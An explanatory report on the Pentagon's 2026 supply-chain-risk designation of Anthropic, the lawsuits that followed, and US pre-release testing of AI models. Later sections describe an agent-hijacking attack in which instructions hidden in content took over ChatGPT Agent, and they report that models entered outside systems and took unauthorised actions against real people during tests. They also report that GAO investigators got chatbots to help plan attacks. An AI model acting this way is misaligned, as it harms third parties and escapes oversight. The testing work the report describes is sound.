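### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a military aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even for payroll.

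On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power over information technology more generally. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

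The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Michael wrote to Amodei that, after seeing Anthropic's latest draft, he thought the two sides were "very close". They did not reach an agreement, and the next day the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the original contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The government could do damage on this scale because it was using its powers as a regulator, not just rejecting a supplier's terms as a customer.

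### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its challenge to the other orders went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction suspending those orders while the case continued. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

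The judge's main finding in her final judgment on 27 August was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company that alleges this must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same thing anyway.

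Government lawyers argued that the risk came from Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, so the company would have been designated even if it had refused silently. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two exclusions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and officials first raised the possibility of a designation only after the dispute became public. In his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and Lin took this to mean that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation. Her last argument is less persuasive, because officials might well have trusted a company that had accepted their terms.

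Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. That mattered because the memo contained a serious technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But a deployed model does not change, and Anthropic has no access to it. To alter Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government did not dispute this in court. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic in particular.

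Lin found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under Section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had skipped required steps and that there was no sign it had considered milder measures. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that her permanent injunction remains in place.

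### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran. But at the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

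On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Henderson dissented.

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate" in FASCSA. The statute applies when "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted features to it, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the words before it. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState. The statute's wording gives him some support, since "extract data" does not mention motive either.

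The two exclusions were only contractual, so the majority also had to explain how they could make Claude unreliable. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to build limits into its models, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. That is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war, but it shows that refusals can surprise a customer.

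The majority also accepted that the department had no reasonable milder option. Reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain, so the department could make a clean break instead. On free speech, Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that officials had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years.

Henderson argued that the majority's reading ignored the statute's references to sabotage and malice. In her view, a contractor that politely insists on a lawful restriction must now give in or risk the government calling it a national security threat. The National Law Review suggests that, under the majority's reasoning, an online software company might count as a supply chain risk because it can "deny" the government its product, just as it can cut off any customer for not paying its bills. FASCSA still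 requires the head of an agency to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the court readily accepted those findings in Anthropic's case, so the requirement may not restrain future secretaries much.

| | California judgment, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit ruling, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
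| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Main reason the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Could notice wait until afterwards? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Orders struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

Anthropic could win on one statute and lose on the other because the two are worded differently. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since the same officials made both designations on the same day. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing the social media posts, which were much angrier than the formal documents. The courts agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

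#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by early December.

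Requests for a rehearing by the full court usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks Anthropic's has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat. That argument may carry less weight with judges who prefer to read only a statute's text.

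Contractors may have to stop using Claude in work for the Pentagon. It is less clear whether that requirement covers an accounting tool that merely contains Claude, so some firms may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. That would bring back some of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his company's place, so his word is not enough to show that he was right. The contract would be better evidence, but only some passages are public, and the parties disagree about one of those passages.

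Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that an amended contract, version P00003, has a clause in which the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with that number.

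OpenAI says that the document was an early draft from the department, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also denies that the clause is in force. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the department needed more time to check.

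OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since parties can discard one version of a document and sign another with the same number. The published evidence doesn't show which version they signed. On either account, the department wanted the clause. If OpenAI is right, the department also made a private concession to it three weeks before Anthropic publicly lost its argument.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" removes limits on what the customer may ask, but the model can still refuse because of its training. By requiring a low refusal rate, the clause would also have removed some of the limits in the model itself. An army can reasonably want both, because a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal unit. But a general limit on refusals would also discourage useful ones, such as a refusal to identify a target from a blurred image.

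Even less is known about the other agreements. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems. These agreements presumably contain the "any lawful use" term because of Hegseth's January order, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents from companies other than OpenAI. In 2025 Google said only that its work would help the department address "defense challenges" and operate more efficiently, without mentioning limits.

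### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on military AI. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws, and courts and military lawyers apply them, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a soldier's equipment might come with a dozen different moral codes, some stricter than the law, and voters could not change them.

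Another argument is practical and does not depend on bad intentions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is itself an operational risk. Michael made a similar point on television in November. He said the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons development is a problem for the whole supply chain.

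Michael described broader restrictions than other accounts do. He said that Anthropic bars weapons development and battlefield management, but RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allows the military. He may have meant Anthropic's commercial terms, which are stricter and would matter to contractors who buy the ordinary product.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and told Michael that his proposals came from understanding how Claude behaves and where it fails. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above the temperature it was tested at without interfering in the air force's command decisions. On this view, Anthropic was refusing to sell Claude for a use that it thought would kill the wrong people, and the department could buy from another company.

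The engine comparison works well for autonomous weapons. Whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer is a factual question, and Anthropic had evidence about it that officials lacked. A limit based on reliability should expire when the model improves. The department could have proposed a joint trial and an agreed standard. If Claude had passed and Anthropic had still refused, the company would have been much harder to defend.

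The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic made a technical claim, that Claude might collect more data than its user intended. But it also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and a more capable Claude would strengthen that objection. The government can fairly reply that such judgements belong to lawmakers, and Anthropic can answer that lawmakers have not yet considered the matter and that nobody should have to help in the meantime.

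Neither side's case justified everything the government did. Democratic authority gives officials a strong reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but no obvious reason to stop a payroll office from using Claude. The government's later dealings with Anthropic also weaken its claim that the company was dangerous. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

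### Protest from staff and outsiders

Some of the strongest support for Anthropic came from employees of its competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology and how it might be misused. These employees had little to gain commercially, since their employers stood to win the business Anthropic lost. On 6 March, protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol in Washington to oppose OpenAI's contract.

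Other briefs came from retired senior officers, former service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The number of briefs is little guide to the law, and they did not persuade the majority in Washington. The trade associations had the most direct interest because they represent government contractors. They reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

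Staff protest influences a company only if the company needs the staff more than the contract. Like the public, these employees could not see most of the terms their employers had signed, so they objected mainly to a general direction and to the government's treatment of Anthropic. A specific clause, such as the one on refusal rates, would have given them something more precise to object to.

### Contracts as a substitute for law

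For a few months, a contract was a poor substitute for a statute limiting how the US military could use a leading AI model for surveillance or autonomous killing. Beyond existing law and the Pentagon's own policies, the main written limits were two lines in one company's usage policy.

The limits covered only one supplier, so they disappeared when the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. Hegseth had already told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. A company that holds out for a restriction bears the whole burden of doing so, and the people the restriction protects may not know it exists.

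Compliance with the limits was also very hard to check. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it could have learned of a breach only by accident or from a leak. The executive's question about the overseas operation may have been an attempt to find out what was going on, and Michael cited it as a reason for the designation. Checking was harder still for outsiders, since even a government lawyer could not say with confidence which version of OpenAI's contract had been signed.

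The parties could also change the terms whenever they liked. People the Pentagon might put under surveillance had no say, and they probably could not sue over a breach because they were not parties to the contract.

Contracts do have the advantage of speed, and they can cover details that would be out of place in a statute, such as which version of a model may be used with which sensor. Congress is slow, and a legal ban on a type of AI might soon be out of date. The argument for legislation is therefore stronger on whether the state may do something at all than on the technical conditions for doing it.

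The "all lawful purposes" clause makes legislation more useful. If Congress barred mass surveillance of Americans with AI, every contract with the clause would immediately exclude that use, whichever company had signed it. No company would lose business by insisting on the limit. Officials who say that elected leaders should set such limits could hardly object in principle. The clause would not protect anyone from uses that Congress left legal, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance.

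Congress could also settle the dispute over FASCSA by stating whether the law covers only suppliers that act with hostile intent. Harris and Cho note that Congress has to weigh oversight of the administration's actions against their effects on innovation, competition and investment. They add that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. The reasons may have been unrelated to the dispute, but export controls are another way the government can put pressure on one company.

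### What bargaining could not settle

The talks failed even though the two sides exchanged detailed emails and drafts from early December to early March, and Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. They were negotiating a purchase, which gave them few ways to handle a disagreement about what the rules should be.

Some of the damage was avoidable. The department claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, and Lin found that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked. A standing technical group of engineers and officials would probably have resolved this quickly. The group could also have tested how reliably Claude performs in targeting, as civilian agencies already test other dangerous capabilities under agreements with AI developers. If the group had included several developers, the department could have learned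 whether Anthropic's doubts applied to every leading model, in which case changing suppliers would not have solved the problem.

Regular consultation would not have made Hegseth accept the exclusions. He had decided in January, as a matter of principle, that no supplier should be able to restrict lawful use. Anthropic was just as firm about surveillance. At most, regular consultation could have narrowed the dispute to surveillance and perhaps shown both sides that Congress should decide that issue.

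The episode has also made future consultation harder, because each side believes the other exploited its good faith. Michael thought Anthropic was using private talks to get publicity. Anthropic saw an executive's question to a vendor cited as evidence that the company threatened national security. In repeated talks, the two sides benefit from candour only if neither expects to be punished for it. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that discovers its model misidentifies targets in fog has a reason to fix the problem quietly or say nothing.

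## What has US consultation on testing dangerous AI models produced?

Several AI companies let US government staff test models before release, so officials can learn about faults without relying on developers to disclose them. The tests have led to fixes. But since June 2026 the Trump administration has kept most of the testing rules from the public, and the accord that six companies signed in September gives government testers no role.

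### How a pre-release test works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with what was then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get major new models before and after release, study how to measure their risks, and suggest improvements. Such a memorandum is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could break its promise to provide models without breaking the law.

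The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued testing. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Some tests can take place on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI, a Commerce Department laboratory, needs their help because the intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that it doesn't.

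The best public account of what a company hands over is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). For tests of its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet made public
- versions of its models without certain guardrails
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
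- the written reasoning of the models that watch users for dangerous requests
- tests with some protections switched off, so that the testers could examine the others separately

A tester with these advantages, which real attackers lack, can find in weeks what an outsider might take much longer to find or might find only after the product is on sale.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that visits websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI's staff got early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and this worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken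 over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British tests were closer to a regular dialogue, with the two teams meeting about once a week from May to August 2025. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, getting past the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), its work with the two institutes began as consultation and grew into access at several stages of a model's development.

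Companies wrote most of these accounts, but NIST and the UK AI Security Institute have both endorsed them, so the repairs are fairly well established. It is less clear how typical they are, since companies have little reason to write blog posts about tests that went badly and led to nothing.

### What officials can do with a bad result

NIST's announcements of the agreements contain no rule for what happens when a model does badly in testing. Officials can tell the company and other agencies, and until recently they could also tell the public. That was enough for ChatGPT Agent because companies have their own reasons to stop criminals from hijacking their customers' accounts. It may not be enough if fixing the problem would delay a launch by months, or if the people at risk are not customers.

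In June 2026 the government took stronger measures. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department barred the company from sharing Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 with foreign nationals. Officials were concerned that users could get around the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality, and made changes to meet the objections. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then released it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions endangered the country's position in the AI race.

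None of these steps depended on the testing agreements. Officials relied on export controls and on the difficulty of refusing a White House request. They got the repairs they wanted, but the controls on Anthropic lasted about two and a half weeks, a long time to lose a new product. Other developers may now be slower to mention a weakness in their safeguards.

### Mythos and the start of a rule

The June order grew out of a warning from Anthropic, which held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to around 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the federal government, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead planned a widely available version of its own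 cyber model with strong safeguards and a more permissive version for vetted defenders. OpenAI briefed American agencies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Anthropic did this while the Pentagon was treating it as a supply chain risk. Officials behaved as if they believed its warning about Mythos. In the last week of April, the office of the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, held one meeting with technology and cyber companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A sceptic could say that the warning also advertised how powerful the model was. The public could not test Mythos to check, but the organisations with access could.

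Officials also began to treat access to Mythos as partly their decision. Anthropic had gone to them voluntarily, and within weeks, by early May, the White House had opposed its plan to extend access to about 70 more organisations. The White House cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government.

### The order of 2 June 2026

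The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, according to Pompilio (2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). One earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. Developers benefit from a shorter review because they lose sales while they wait, but that alone doesn't prove they asked for it.

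The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set officials two tasks and gave them 60 days, until 1 August.

They had to build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify.

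They also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order, the government's access can start up to 30 days before a model is released to the trusted partners. News reports usually count the 30 days back from public release instead. If a developer planned to give a model to hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September under the order. Under the usual description, they could have it only from 2 October, a day after the hospitals and banks.

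The 30-day review window is a maximum. A developer can offer officials only five days, and it can release the model before they have finished (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order rules out using its review section to create a licensing system, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

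Mythos probably influenced what the order covers. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, although officials were reportedly worried about biological weapons too. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model under the order. A company can thus direct officials' attention to a particular danger by being the first to raise it, without asking for anything.

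### Who saw a draft?

Four news organisations gave accounts of what companies knew before officials briefed them on 4 August, and the accounts do not match.

| Account | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline |
| CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* | Major AI companies worked closely with the White House on drafting the order and the framework, but were unsure of the final details |
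| Semafor | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details of the framework |
| Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* | Companies reviewed the "current draft" at the meeting, and it was unclear whether it was final |

The first three accounts could all be right. Three companies may have commented on an early draft, and officials may then have finished it without showing it to them again. This reading fits CNN's account best. But if Semafor's sources meant that the companies had seen nothing at all, Axios must be wrong about the feedback. Forlini's account is also hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement that staff had completed the framework by the deadline.

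All four rely at least partly on anonymous sources. Nobody has published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened the framework, strengthened it or corrected its mistakes.

### A framework that nobody published

At the staff-level meeting on 4 August, officials told the companies that the White House would not release the framework. But they also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The order had classified only the benchmark, but an official told Axios that the White House did not have to share something widely just because it was unclassified. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

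Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration would review them.

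Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what the public will get than testing an early version, but it leaves less time to fix problems. A company can change a filter in a day, but if testers find in the fourth week that the model itself has to be retrained, the company must postpone the launch or release the model with a known fault.

During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. This addresses a gap, since an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Very strict limits would defeat part of the purpose, though, because engineers need access to the model to repair it.

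The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That spares their developers a review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The omission is odd on safety grounds because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

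The open models that worry Washington most are Chinese. Their makers are very unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but American officials can still test them after release. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

That publication was an exception, because in June officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

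### The accord of 29 September 2026

The next public step came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during testing. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments plus signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

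1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

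Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic and Meta also signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord, the testing agreements and the August briefing therefore involve different sets of companies.

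| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Reported at the 4 August meeting | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | not named | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | no | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | no | yes | yes |

The layers are sensible, and many developers already had internal safety teams. The external assessment is the most valuable addition, but Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and decide how much to show it.

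Under the White House AI accord, companies are to "establish standards and best practices" among themselves at regular meetings, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Competitors who meet to agree on how they will develop a product take a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If a regulator consulted the companies and then wrote the standards itself, the companies would have less to agree on among themselves.

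Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord allows that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Congress is considering the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which includes similar requirements for risk management and independent evaluation and would give oversight to a civilian-led body.

#### What has followed

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Trump has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

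Nobody has explained who will check that the companies keep their word. The obvious candidate is CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, but it is struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing research, and two former officials said staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear politics could now influence its findings, others hope that being close to the president will bring it money and attention, and both could happen.

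The accord covers the companies as well as the people who signed it, so Nvidia remains bound after Huang's removal, though the commitment is only a moral one.

### Cryptography, the best case for secrecy

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

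On 2 December the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

Publishing the method would have helped attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The companies' silence also does limited harm to others, because the new standards are public and a bank can move to them without knowing which algorithm is weak. Two competitors found weaknesses separately, and a foreign agency has confirmed the finding, so the public does not have to rely on one company's word.

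Even here, secrecy creates mistrust between rivals. China has to assume that American intelligence now knows of a weakness that Chinese experts may not know about. Because the NSA breaks codes as well as defending networks, China cannot tell whether the United States will only repair the flaw or also use it. An announcement without details does little to ease this security dilemma.

### What secrecy protects, and whom it shuts out

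Classifying the benchmark has a similar justification. A test loses its value if developers can train on the questions, and a test of hacking ability may contain working attacks. The passing score is also sensitive, because a company that knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it.

It is much harder to see what the government protects by hiding the framework, which is supposed to cover issues including confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. A foreign hacker would learn little from these rules, but smaller American developers need them to decide whether to take part in the reviews. Firms that have not seen them may stay out. Forlini reports that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

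Allied governments are no better informed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, Anthropic for the first time left the British institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models, Mythos 5.1, while giving access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This also deprives Americans of information. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With CAISI's reports on pause, the British were giving the American public information about American models that its own government was not.

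Members of Congress asked in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also said that the public cannot judge the benchmarks or who helped shape the framework. Adam Thierer, a critic of regulation at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

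A Semafor columnist offers a more innocent explanation, that the government doesn't yet have a mature method to hide. This is believable, given how loosely officials had reportedly defined the main terms. It is also a reason to publish, because outside researchers could help improve a weak method.

| Promise | Made by | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to new models before release | Five developers, 2024 to 2026 | That the agreements exist, and whichever repairs the companies describe |
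| A review framework by 1 August | Trump's order | An official's word that staff finished it on time |
| No licensing of AI models | Trump's order | The order's text, and the limits that officials placed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Independent external assessment | Six companies, September 2026 | Whether a company names its assessor, but not how much the assessor saw |
| Oversight by an independent board committee | Six companies, September 2026 | Whether the committee exists, if the company announces it |
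| Regular meetings on safety standards | Six companies, September 2026 | Any standard that the companies choose to publish |

Officials could publish far more without giving away how they test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, did so in November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and tried to plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted at first, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

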